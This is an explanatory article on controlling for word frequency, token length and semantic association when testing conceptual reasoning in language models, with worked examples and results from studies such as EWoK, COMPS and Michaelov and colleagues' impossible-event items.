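# Controlling for Word Frequency, Word Length and Semantic Association in Tests of Conceptual Reasoning in Language Models

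## What a concept test measures and which word properties interfere

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Concept tests are one of the main tools psychologists and computer scientists use to study how far those probabilities reflect knowledge of the world. The right answer in a concept test depends on what a concept implies, such as that only a living being can discover something. But right answers also tend to contain words that are common, short or closely linked to the rest of the sentence, so a model that favoured such words could do well on the test without having learned the concept.

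*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of models on items such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the...". Four possible endings are "doctor", "guest", "medication" and "stamp". A doctor is the obvious discoverer and a guest is a surprising but possible one, while medication and stamps cannot discover anything. Anyone who knows this will rank "doctor" above "stamp". But "doctor" also appears near "cure" and "disease" in a great deal of writing, and "stamp" rarely does, so a model that had stored only links between words would rank them the same way. Comparing "guest" with "medication" is more informative, because knowing who can discover things favours "guest", while the link to "disease" favours "medication".

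The critical word is the one that decides whether the sentence makes sense. Two sentences form a minimal pair if they differ only in that word or in one other small way.

### Scoring models and people

The most direct score is the log probability of a sentence. The model takes the sentence as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability in light of everything before it. The score is the sum of the logarithms:

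log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + ...

The model counts as correct if the sensible sentence gets the higher total log probability. In a minimal pair that differs only in "doctor" and "stamp", the terms before the critical word are the same in both sentences and cancel. If a model gave "doctor" a probability of 0.2 and "stamp" 0.0001, the natural logarithms would be −1.6 and −9.2. The sensible sentence would then score 7.6 higher, apart from any difference in the log probability of the full stop.

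*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter item with two contexts and two target sentences. In one example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. One target says the piano is to Ali's right, and the other says it is to Ali's left. The model must score each target higher after the matching context than after the other one. It earns a full point for getting both targets right and half a point for one, so a model that ignores the context scores 50%.

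The other two methods put the question in words. In a forced choice, the prompt shows both options and asks for the number of the better one. In a numerical rating, it shows one sentence and asks how plausible it is, say from 1 to 7. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared the methods on pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The base version of Mistral, a small open model, scored 82% by log probability, 63% by forced choice and 46% by rating. A version further trained to follow instructions scored 73%, 84% and 61%. So the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), had already found that direct probabilities were a better guide than prompts on average. Their tests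 included 395 pairs that differ only in the last word ("The archer released the arrow/interview"). These results come from models of 2023 and earlier. Many developers of newer systems restrict access to log probabilities, so outside researchers have to use prompts.

People can't report log probabilities, so they choose or rate instead. The two methods seem to give similar results: in a pilot study by Ivanova and colleagues, people's ratings and choices correlated at 0.96. In *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension*, Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland (2021) asked six native speakers to rate the sentence about the cure and others like it, 155 in all, from 1 to 7, with all the endings in view. Endings of the "doctor" kind averaged 6.7, the "guest" kind 1.7, the "medication" kind 1.3 and the "stamp" kind 1.0. Most of the spread is between the expected "doctor"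 endings and the other three, and "guest" endings scored less than half a point above "medication" endings.

Human-model agreement is how closely a model's scores follow people's across the same items. At item level, each item has one number from people (an average rating, or the share who chose correctly) and one from the model, and agreement is the correlation between the two sets of numbers. At category level, the researcher averages the items within each category and correlates the averages. The two correlations can differ considerably. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, had people choose between two completions of everyday scenarios, and scored each model by the gap between its raw scores (logits) for the right and the wrong word. For gemma-4-12b, the correlation between category averages was 0.89. They describe the item-level agreement within categories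 as moderate. Averaging is useful because it reduces noise, but it also leaves few data points, and any word property that differs between categories can then raise the correlation.

Agreement with human judgments also differs from accuracy. Participants in the study by Ivanova and colleagues often wrongly accepted that a bakery to the north of Chao lies to the south once Chao turns around, so a model that answers correctly agrees less with people.

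### Frequency, length and association

**Frequency** is how often a word occurs in a body of text. Raw counts depend on the size of the collection, so van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014), in *SUBTLEX-UK*, proposed the Zipf scale:

Zipf = log10(occurrences per million words) + 3

One step on the scale is a tenfold difference. "Work" stands at about 6, "bedroom" at 5, "muffin" at 4, "dumpling" at 3 and "doorkeeper" at 2. The logarithm of zero does not exist, so for words missing from the collection van Heuven and colleagues add 1 to every count and enlarge the total slightly to make room for unseen words. Their collection of British television subtitles has 201.336 million words and 0.159 million distinct ones. A word that occurs 2,014 times therefore gets

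log10(2,015 / (201.336 + 0.159)) + 3 = log10(10.0) + 3 = 4.0

and a word that never occurs gets 0.7. Other collections give somewhat different values. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Multifaceted neural representation of words in naturalistic language*, note that researchers have estimated English word frequency from more than 15 of them. For a language model the relevant collection would be its own training text, and television subtitles are only a stand-in for that.

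**Length** for a human reader is the number of letters. For a model it is the number of tokens into which its vocabulary splits the word, so one eight-letter word may be a single token and another may be three. Each additional token adds a log probability that is zero or negative, so it can lower a word's score but never raise it. Suppose one word is a single token with probability 0.01, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. Their scores are −4.6 and −5.5, so the short word wins. Dividing each score by the number of tokens, an obvious correction, reverses the result. The long word now wins with an average of −1.8 per token, because the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict from the first. The effect of this choice varies in practice. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found that the models'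 relative performance was nearly the same with raw scores as with a combination that included normalized ones.

**Semantic association** is the strength of the link between a word and another word or its context. It is the hardest of the three properties to define, and researchers measure it in ways that are not equivalent.

To collect free-association norms, researchers show people a cue word and ask for the first word that comes to mind. The strength of the link between the cue and a particular reply is the share of people who give that reply. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) uses data in which 47% of people replied "sand" to "beach", a strength of 0.47. The strength from "sand" back to "beach" may be quite different. The norms reflect links from experience as well as from reading. They miss weak links, because most pairs of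 words never occur as cue and reply and so score zero. They also cover only single words, whereas the critical word in a test follows a whole sentence.

Co-occurrence counts come from text: how often do two words appear in the same paragraph, or within a few words of each other? Common words appear near everything, so the usual correction compares the count with what chance would produce. This is pointwise mutual information:

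PMI(a, b) = log2( P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

If each of two words occurs in 1,000 out of a million passages, we would expect one passage to contain both by chance. If 64 do, the PMI is log2(64) = 6. These counts cover far more word pairs than any survey could, and they come from the kind of text models train on. But they don't record who did what to whom, and they underrepresent facts people rarely write down, such as that bananas are yellow. They can also miss the link between near-synonyms that seldom appear together because a writer picks one or the other.

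Word vectors deal with that last problem. A program represents each word by a list of numbers derived from the company it keeps, so that "road" and "street" come out alike even if they rarely meet. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues used latent semantic analysis, an early method that starts from counts of words in paragraphs and compresses them to about 300 numbers per word. They averaged the cosines between the critical word and each content word before it. "Doctor" endings came to 0.23 on average, "medication" endings to 0.19, and both "guest" and "stamp" endings to 0.04. Ivanova and colleagues instead add up the vectors of all the words in a context and compare the sum with that of the target. A sum has no word order, so "Ali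 pays Chao" and "Chao pays Ali" get the same vector. Cosines also run together different kinds of relation. Yang and colleagues point out that similarity between vectors reflects both shared situations (doctor and cure) and shared kinds (doctor and nurse), while association norms reflect mainly shared situations. Opposites are a further weakness: "left" and "right" keep much the same company, and a concept test may turn on the difference between them.

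Measures of semantic association can differ in how well they predict human word recognition. People recognise a word faster after a related one, and Hutchison, Balota and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting semantic priming at the item level*, tried to predict the size of this effect for 300 pairs of words. Association strength from the first word to the second predicted it consistently, but similarity from latent semantic analysis did not predict it. A researcher who controls for "association" by one measure may therefore leave much of the variation in another uncontrolled.

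The properties also do not vary independently. Hutchison and colleagues observe that strong associates tend to be common words. For example, "cheese" is a strong associate of "mouse" and is much more common than "gerbil", which is similar in meaning to "mouse" but is not an associate.

### How a confound can produce a perfect score

A confound is a property that varies along with the one under test and could produce the same result. If sensible endings were more common than odd ones but frequency had no effect on the scores, frequency would not be a confound.

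With log probability there is always something to worry about, because frequency is part of the score. By the definition of conditional probability,

log P(word | context) = log P(word) + log( P(word and context) / (P(word) × P(context)) )

The first term is the word's frequency on a logarithmic scale. The second is the PMI between the word and everything before it. It includes everything the context contributes, whether that is a loose association between "disease" and "medication" or the knowledge that medication does not discover things. A rare word has a lower first term, so it needs a higher second term to reach the same probability as a common word. Ivanova and colleagues compare the same target word in paired contexts, which removes the first term but leaves the second intact.

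A hypothetical model ignores the context and scores a sentence by the Zipf value of its critical word. The table shows four items for this model. The Zipf values come from van Heuven and colleagues and are rounded to whole numbers. The human figures are invented for illustration and represent the difference between people's average ratings of the two endings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Sentence | Sensible ending (Zipf) | Odd ending (Zipf) | Model's gap | People's gap |
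|---|---|---|---|---|
| For breakfast he ate a ... | muffin (4) | beanstalk (3) | 1 | 4.2 |
| She painted the walls of the ... | bedroom (5) | dumpling (3) | 2 | 5.1 |
| For the picnic they found a quiet ... | spot (5) | airstream (2) | 3 | 4.8 |
| She took the train to ... | work (6) | neckwear (2) | 4 | 5.7 |

The model picks the sensible ending four times out of four, and its gaps correlate with people's at 0.87, but it has no concept of breakfast. The sensible word is also the shorter one in every row, so a model that merely favoured short words would also score perfectly, and readers could not distinguish the two models from the table.

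Suppose we add a fifth item, "The hotel entrance was guarded by a ...", with "doorkeeper" (2) as the sensible ending and "bedroom" (5) as the odd one, and people's gap is 5.0. The model now gets four out of five, which still looks respectable, but the correlation drops to 0.32. An item in which the word property and the concept favor different endings is more informative than several in which they favor the same one.

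Real models are not this crude, and researchers disagree about how much of their success comes from word statistics. Some think much of it does, so performance and agreement with people should fall sharply once frequency, length and association stop favouring the right answer. Others think these properties raise scores, but that a substantial part of what models get right reflects knowledge of concepts and survives the controls. Still others reject the contrast between word statistics and conceptual knowledge, because people also reason by association, and a test that removes association removes part of the ability it is meant to measure.

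## The case that word statistics explain much of the apparent success

The hypothetical model that favoured common words scored perfectly on four items without any concept of breakfast. Real models are more complex, but the sceptical view requires only that word frequency, length and association influence their scores and favour the right answer in most ordinary tests. If so, a high test score is weak evidence of conceptual knowledge, and accuracy should fall sharply on items where the same properties favour a wrong answer.

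### Frequency

A word's log probability in a given context is the sum of two terms, one for how common the word is overall and one for how much the context raises or lowers its probability. The second term is closer to what a concept test is meant to measure.

Take the sentence "The hotel entrance was guarded by a ...". A Zipf value of Z corresponds to a probability of 10^(Z − 9), so "doorkeeper" (Zipf 2) starts at 10^−7 and "bedroom" (Zipf 5) at 10^−4. Suppose the context makes "doorkeeper" 10,000 times as likely as usual. "Bedroom" gets a lift too, since hotels have bedrooms, but only by a factor of 20. In base-10 logarithms the scores are:

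doorkeeper: −7 + 4.0 = −3.0

bedroom: −4 + 1.3 = −2.7

"Bedroom" wins by a factor of two, although it fits the context 500 times less well.

Even a perfect predictor would tend to give rare words low probabilities. If writers seldom use "doorkeeper" even when they write about hotels, a low probability for the word is a good forecast of what they will write, but a poor measure of whether the word makes sense. Showing that models rely on frequency more than they should requires evidence from actual models.

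Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how well simple word statistics predict the probabilities that language models assign to words. They took 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in training, with up to 12 billion parameters, and recorded the log probability each gave to about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences. They then tried to predict these log probabilities from the word's frequency, how often it follows the four words before it in a large body of text, and the cosine between its vector and the average vector of its context. Early in training, when the influence of frequency peaks, these three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance. The share then fell, but it stayed at half or more even in the largest models. Frequency still had a separate effect after the regression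 controlled for the four preceding words, so the models overpredicted common words.

Half the variance is a lot, but it is variance across ordinary text, where much of the difference is presumably between words like "the" and words like "cathedral", while a concept test usually compares two nouns. Counts of five-word sequences also contain many facts, so a model that matches the counts may still have learned the facts. The three quantities fit worst in the largest models late in training, when those models do best on standard benchmarks, and whatever else the models have learned by then is in the unexplained variance.

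Word frequency can also create agreement between models and people. Earlier work had reported that people find a metaphor more novel when its words have higher surprisal, the negative log probability a model assigns to them. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, checked this with eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from every stage of training. Word frequency predicted people's ratings better than surprisal did. The link between surprisal and novelty was strongest early in training, at about the time surprisal was becoming most closely tied to frequency. The apparent agreement about metaphors may have arisen because rare words raised both surprisal and people's novelty ratings.

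English speakers prefer "radio and television" to "television and radio" partly because they have met that order more often and partly because of general habits such as putting short words first. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, found that the preferences of the language models they tested came only from experience with the particular phrase. This is a test of style rather than of concepts, but the models could have learned the general habits from their training text.

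### Subtracting frequency

The obvious remedy is to drop the first term and keep the second. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed a version of this for multiple-choice questions, reasoning that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" the higher probability when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

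Their score compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral string:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral string)

For the question "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", the neutral string is just "because". Estimates of the answer's probability with no preceding text were not used because they varied wildly, since models are rarely trained to produce fragments without context.

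The table gives the largest GPT-3's percentage accuracy on five of their tests. In the first column of figures, each answer's score is its probability after the neutral string alone, without the question.

| Test | Without the question | Summed log probability | Averaged per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 11 | 33 | 44 | 58 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 16 | 61 | 57 | 67 |
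| COPA (cause and effect) | 56 | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 36 | 74 | 67 | 63 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 44 | 58 | 77 | 54 |

On HellaSwag, which has four options per question, a model that ignored the passage scored 44%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The sceptical view predicts this kind of result. But on OpenBookQA, which also has four options, the same method scored 11%. The likeliest phrases were mostly wrong answers, and removing their advantage raised accuracy from 33% to 58%, so word statistics were hiding success on that test. The assumption that frequency usually favours the right answer therefore has to be checked for each test.

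The correction gave the best or joint-best result on 10 of 16 datasets for this model, but it did worse than summed log probabilities on ARC Easy, where many right answers are stock phrases whose scores the correction lowers. It also has a weakness on HellaSwag, where many wrong answers are strange in any context, because dividing by the answer's own probability removes the evidence of that strangeness.

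The correction also has a bias towards rare words. No probability can exceed 1, so context can raise the probability of "bedroom" by a factor of at most 10,000, but that of "doorkeeper" by up to ten million. Subtracting the first term gives the right result for the hotel sentence, but in another sentence it could give the highest score to a rare word that fits badly. Above all, the second term still contains everything the context contributes, including loose association, so "bedroom" can still score highest because hotels have bedrooms, even when the correction has removed the advantage it gets from being common.

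Researchers who score whole sentences have used a similar correction, SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio). As *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) sets it out, SLOR subtracts the sentence's log probability based on word frequencies alone, then divides by the sentence's length:

SLOR = (log P_model(S) − log P_frequency(S)) / length(S)

SLOR assumes that every model needs the same full correction for word frequency and length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, instead fitted the correction for each model to human ratings of how natural 1,450 English sentences sound. The best weight for frequency was below SLOR's full weight in every model they tested, and it was lower in larger models, which also agreed better with people. For two of the larger Pythia models, fitting the corrections raised the correlation with human ratings by up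 to 0.17 over SLOR. The researchers traced the lower weights to larger models being better at predicting rare words from context.

That weighs against extrapolating from small models, though all the models still needed some correction. The two sentences in each pair were equally plausible, so the result concerns grammar and may not carry over to tests of concepts.

### Length

Summed log probabilities tend to favour short words over long ones. Long words are often rare, and a model may also waste a little probability on wrong tokens at each extra step, which Holtzman and colleagues mention as one explanation for the bias. Suppose the first token of a ten-token answer effectively determines the other nine, but the model gives each of those nine a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The answer's score then falls by 0.95 for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

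Averaging removes this penalty and rewards predictable padding. Take "The café serves lunch ..." with the endings "at noon" and "in the middle of the night", and suppose the model gives the tokens these probabilities:

| Ending | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| at noon | 0.2, 0.1 | −3.9 | −2.0 |
| in the middle of the night | 0.1, 0.3, 0.02, 0.95, 0.8, 0.7 | −8.0 | −1.3 |

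The sensible ending is about 63 times as probable, so it has the higher total log probability. The ending with lunch in the middle of the night has the higher average, because once "middle" has appeared, the rest of the phrase is highly predictable. Tjuatja and colleagues found the same tendency in real scores. Dividing by length overcorrected in every model, and the scores of short sentences had to be raised somewhat to compensate.

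In the GPT-3 results above, switching from sums to averages raised the HellaSwag score by 20 points and lowered the ARC Easy score by 7, with the same model and questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging sometimes works because it roughly corrects for frequency. Tokenizers tend to produce pieces of similar frequency, so the number of pieces roughly indicates how rare the whole string is.

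The length bias comes from scoring answers by log probability, so it can't be assumed to appear when a chat model states its choice in words. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to complete sentences with one of two words, such as "math" or "mathematics". It picked the shorter word only 26% of the time when the sentence made the meaning predictable, and 20% when it did not. The bias is also less of a risk in tests with a single critical word, provided that both candidates are single tokens.

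### Association

Related words tend to appear near each other in coherent text, so training a model to predict the next word rewards it for raising the probability of anything related to the preceding words. Misra and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2020 with BERT, a model that fills in blanks. As Michaelov, Levy and Bergen describe it, putting the word "airplane" by itself before "I want to become a ..." made BERT more likely to fill the blank with "pilot". Putting "table" there did not have the same effect. Psychologists call the corresponding effect in people priming.

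Later models show the same tendency in text they write. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) gives an example from GPT-4o, which continued "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". And Cai and colleagues found that ChatGPT overlooked more errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. It was more likely to let pass a question about Snoopy the black and white cat than one about Snoopy the black and white mouse. (Snoopy is a dog.)

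A small calculation shows how association can defeat knowledge that a model does have. Suppose "guest" and "medication" are equally common, at 1 in 100,000. The model has learned that the words "was discovered by the" call for a living being, so it multiplies "guest" by 5 and "medication" by 0.1. But "cure" and "disease" multiply "medication" by 100 and leave "guest" alone:

guest: 0.00001 × 5 = 0.00005

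medication: 0.00001 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.0001

"Medication" ends up twice as probable as "guest", although what the model had learned about who can discover things favoured "guest" by a factor of 50. Subtracting word frequency would not change this result, because the two words are equally common. A wrong answer on such an item shows that association outweighed whatever the model had learned about the concept, not that it had learned nothing.

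### When association favours the impossible

The most direct evidence for the sceptical view comes from Michaelov and colleagues, who built their comparisons from items like the one about the cure. They argue that earlier tests did not separate whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether the word that completes it is related to the context. In most tests the right answer is possible, typical and related, so it is hard to tell which of these a model responds to.

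The English items have a fifth ending, "patient", in addition to "doctor", "guest", "medication" and "stamp". It is possible and related to the context, although patients do not typically discover cures. Only "guest" and "stamp" are unrelated to the context. The Mandarin items instead vary the verb, so that a student solves, hangs, baffles or restrains a maths problem. A student cannot baffle a maths problem, but "baffle" is closely related to the topic. Each comparison used 154 pairs in English or 57 in Mandarin. The study gives the number of models as 35, but its full English results list 40. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

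The table gives the English accuracy, in per cent, of Llama 3.1 8B (an open model from Meta) and the lowest and highest accuracy among all the models listed.

| Possible against impossible ending | Association favours | Llama 3.1 8B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor / stamp | the possible ending | 100 | 96–100 |
| doctor / medication | neither | 98 | 86–98 |
| patient / stamp | the possible ending | 97 | 87–99 |
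| patient / medication | neither | 79 | 69–79 |
| guest / stamp | neither | 79 | 68–85 |
| guest / medication | the impossible ending | 31 | 17–43 |

In the last four rows the possible ending is always atypical, so the main difference between them is association. Llama's accuracy is 97% when association helps, 79% when it is neutral and 31% when it hurts. The models did no better in Mandarin. With "hung" against "baffled", accuracy ranged from 22% to 50%, and 24 of the 25 models scored below chance. Testing only doctors and stamps would have made these models appear to have an excellent grasp of what can discover a cure.

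The middle rows give less support to the sceptical view. With association roughly even, English accuracy was still well above 50% in every model, so either the models have some knowledge of what is possible or another word property helped them. In Mandarin, however, accuracy for "hung" against "restrained", neither of which is related to the problem, was between 47% and 69%, and several models were at or below chance. Some of the Mandarin items may be faulty, because nobody seems to have asked Mandarin speakers to rate those sentences for plausibility.

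To separate the influences, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression to the individual English items. It used the association, typicality and frequency of both critical words to predict whether a model got a pair right, and it allowed for differences between models and between sentences. They then removed one predictor at a time and used a chi-squared statistic to measure how much worse the regression fitted. A larger value means a greater loss of fit.

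| Property | For the possible word | For the impossible word |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the context | 176 | 198 |
| Typicality (people's plausibility ratings) | 129 | 127 |
| Frequency | 394 | 303 |

All six effects were highly significant. A higher value for the possible word made a correct answer more likely, and a higher value for the impossible word made it less likely. Frequency had the largest test statistics, although the paper focuses mostly on association. These statistics measure loss of fit, not percentage points of accuracy, so they are a poor guide to which property matters most. But they do mean that association may not explain the whole collapse, and Michaelov and colleagues describe frequency as a possible confound to examine in future work. The analysis did not include word length as a predictor.

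The typicality result is harder to interpret. People's typicality ratings predicted the models' success even after the regression controlled for association and frequency. Sceptics can say that the models have merely learned which events people usually write about, though a more generous reader might count that as part of knowing about the world.

### Size and training

The problem persisted in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. Accuracy on "guest" against "medication" never rose above chance. On the other comparisons, accuracy generally rose with training, and the larger models finished highest.

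The 6.9-billion-parameter model is typical. Before training, when its answers were close to random, it scored 45% on "doctor" against "medication" and 47% on "guest" against "medication". After training, it scored 93% on the first comparison and 28% on the second. Both changes happened because the model had learned which words are associated with diseases.

Larger models did not consistently score higher in other families either. The 7-billion-parameter model in Google's first Gemma series scored 41%, while the 9-billion-parameter model in the second scored 17%, the lowest of all. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model scored 38% and the largest 39%. These results weigh against the expectation that scale alone will fix the problem, though the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters.

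### How far the result reaches

With 154 pairs, a single model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points. The best English score, 43%, is therefore not clearly below chance, but 17% is. In Mandarin, the margin is about 13 points for scores near 50%. It is somewhat reassuring that so many models fall on the same side of chance, but they all answered the same items, so any fault in the items would affect them all.

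The study also covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living one can. Such sentences sometimes have a figurative reading, though Vega-Mendoza and colleagues wrote the English ones to avoid this. People also rated the impossible sentences as significantly less plausible than the possible ones. Models can do better with other kinds of impossibility. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that model probabilities separate impossible events from inconceivable ones and broadly follow people's ratings of how likely events are. But its items were not designed so that semantic association favored the wrong answer.

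Scoring by sentence probability is also a problem, because a sentence's probability reflects everything that affects what people write, not only whether the event is possible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) raises the same problem for grammar, after comparing sentences that break rules of syntax, meaning and usage. Sentence probabilities may also obscure information that a model holds. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated possible from impossible sentences more reliably using the internal activity of models with at least 2 billion parameters than using sentence probabilities, including on adversarial items of this kind.

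There appear to be no published scores on the same contrast for the leading models of 2026. Most people now use chat models, which have had extensive further training and can reason before they answer. If asked directly, such a model is unlikely to say that a medication could discover a cure, and these results don't imply that it would.

The closest recent evidence concerns word frequency. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) told nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that a familiar Mandarin noun had a new meaning (the word for "programmer" might now mean "apple") and asked them to translate sentences containing it. The models adopted the new meaning in 71% of cases for common nouns, 75% for nouns of middling frequency and 79% for rare ones. They were more likely to keep the old meaning when the noun was common, as the sceptical view would predict,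 although the pooled figures do not show how strong the effect is in GPT-5.5. Context made a bigger difference than frequency. The models adopted the new meaning 64% of the time in sentences that suited the old one, and 86% of the time in sentences where only the new one made sense, such as those about ripeness.

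## The case that conceptual knowledge remains after controls

A model that relied only on frequency, length and association would perform at chance on items where those properties favour neither answer. In the English tests by Michaelov and colleagues, models stayed above chance when association was about even, and every model still usually preferred the unlikely discoverer of a cure to the impossible one. On the view that conceptual knowledge remains after controls, a result like this means that models track differences between concepts, if only weakly. It is difficult to build tests in which the word properties are neutral. Some researchers have tried to do so through the design of the items, and others have looked inside the model.

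### Two contexts and two targets

Ivanova and colleagues designed EWoK so that the probability of a sentence on its own could not give the answer. In the piano item, Ali faces a piano and turns left or right. If he turns left, the piano ends up on his right. A model might give the two targets these (invented) log probabilities:

| Target | After "turns left" | After "turns right" |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is right of Ali | −14.0 | −15.0 |
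| The piano is left of Ali | −12.5 | −12.0 |

The second target is more likely in both columns, so a test that compared the two targets after each context would mark this model wrong whenever Ali turned left. EWoK instead compares the two figures within each row. Here −14.0 is higher than −15.0 and −12.0 is higher than −12.5, so the model earns the full point. Anything that makes the "left" sentence likely in general, such as common words or few tokens, adds the same amount to both figures in its row and cancels out.

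Semantic association does not cancel out, because the two contexts usually contain different words. Its effect varies by item, as these examples show. The first two are EWoK templates with names filled in.

| Context | Target that fits | Association favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ali is polite (or rude) towards Chao | Ali is respecting (or insulting) Chao | the right match |
| Ali pays salary to Chao (or Chao to Ali) | Ali is Chao's boss (or Chao is Ali's) | neither |
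| Ali faces the piano and turns left (or right) | The piano is right (or left) of Ali | the wrong match |

A model can get the first row right using only the link between "polite" and "respecting". In the last row, a model that tended to repeat words would get both comparisons wrong. The middle row is the best controlled, because both contexts contain the same words and so do both targets. A model could still get it right by keeping the names in the same order, but that shortcut fails on other templates, such as one in which a person who likes the first object less than the second must prefer the second to the first.

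Ivanova and colleagues generated 4,374 items in 11 domains from about 880 templates, each with five sets of names, objects and places. They scored 20 open models by log probability and recruited 1,262 US residents to rate from 1 to 5 how much sense each combination made. People scored 0.95, while the models averaged 0.73 and the best, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80. None of the models was newer than Llama 3, so these figures describe open models as of early 2024.

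| Domain | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Social relations | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Physical dynamics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Agent properties | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Spatial relations | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Models do best in the domain that includes polite and rude behaviour and worst in the one that includes left and right, which is roughly what the sceptical view would predict. Swapping the names and objects should make no difference, but it also changed some scores. Those of phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, ranged from 0.69 to 0.76 across the five versions.

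Ivanova and colleagues used their summed word vectors as a baseline to test how well association alone would do on EWoK. The baseline scored only 0.39, below the 0.50 that a model ignoring the context gets, probably in large part because of ties. When two contexts contain the same words, their sums are identical, so neither comparison comes out higher and the baseline gets no credit. The low score is therefore weak evidence that association usually favors the wrong answer in EWoK.

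Although the summed-vector baseline did badly, the 2024 preprint reported that its accuracy across domains and versions predicted the models' accuracy but not people's. The later published version omits this claim. Even if it holds, the result for people is less informative than the result for models, because people scored so close to the maximum in most domains that any baseline would have little variation to predict. The models tended to do better where association helped, as sceptics would expect, but they also scored much higher than the baseline.

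### Why frequency seemed to lower accuracy

When Ivanova and colleagues first compared accuracy with the average frequency of the words in an item, both models and people did worse on items with more common words. This was the opposite of what the researchers expected. It happened because the two hardest domains for models, spatial relations and physical relations, also have the most common words.

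Invented figures for 200 items show how this can happen:

| Domain | Words | Items | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | rarer | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Social | more common | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Spatial | rarer | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Spatial | more common | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| Both | rarer | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Both | more common | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Within each domain, common words raise accuracy by five points. In the pooled rows, they appear to lower it by ten points because most items with common words are spatial.

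Ivanova and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of a correct answer, to all the items and models at once. The predictors were the domain, the design of the item, the average word frequency and the number of words. Frequency now had a positive effect of 0.07 for each standard deviation, and the number of words a negative effect of 0.04. Both effects were statistically significant but small, amounting to about 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points at 73% accuracy. The frequency effect cannot be a simple preference for common targets, since the design cancels that out. Perhaps models have learned more about words that appear more often in their training data.

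Domain remained significant after these adjustments. Converted back to percentages, the estimates for a typical item are about 87% for social interactions and 60% for spatial relations, almost the same gap as in the raw scores. Frequency and length therefore do not explain why models did so much worse on "left" and "right" than on "polite" and "rude". But the regression left out the word-vector baseline, so association could still account for part of the difference between domains. This makes the domain effect weaker evidence for conceptual knowledge than its significance suggests.

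Another result from the same regression supports the second view more strongly. The estimated effect of having contexts that differ only in the order of names or objects was 0.0. Association that ignores word order doesn't help on those items, so models that relied heavily on it should have done clearly worse on them than on the rest.

### Wrong answers close to the right one

Choosing wrong answers that resemble the right one also makes word statistics less useful. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tests whether models assign properties to the right things, using pairs such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". Its data come from a collection of properties that 123 people listed for everyday concepts. People leave out obvious properties (only 6 of the 152 animals had "can breathe" on their lists), so *COMPS* uses an extended version with the gaps filled in by hand. This version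 covers 521 concepts and 3,645 properties and yielded 49,280 pairs.

For each concept that has a property, they looked for the most similar concept that lacks it. They did this by three measures of similarity and added a random choice. For "has striped patterns", with the zebra as the right answer, the wrong ones were:

| How they chose the wrong concept | Wrong concept | Similarity to zebra |
|---|---|---|
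| Taxonomy | horse | 0.88 |
| Shared properties | deer | 0.63 |
| Co-occurrence | giraffe | 0.75 |
| Random draw | bat | – |

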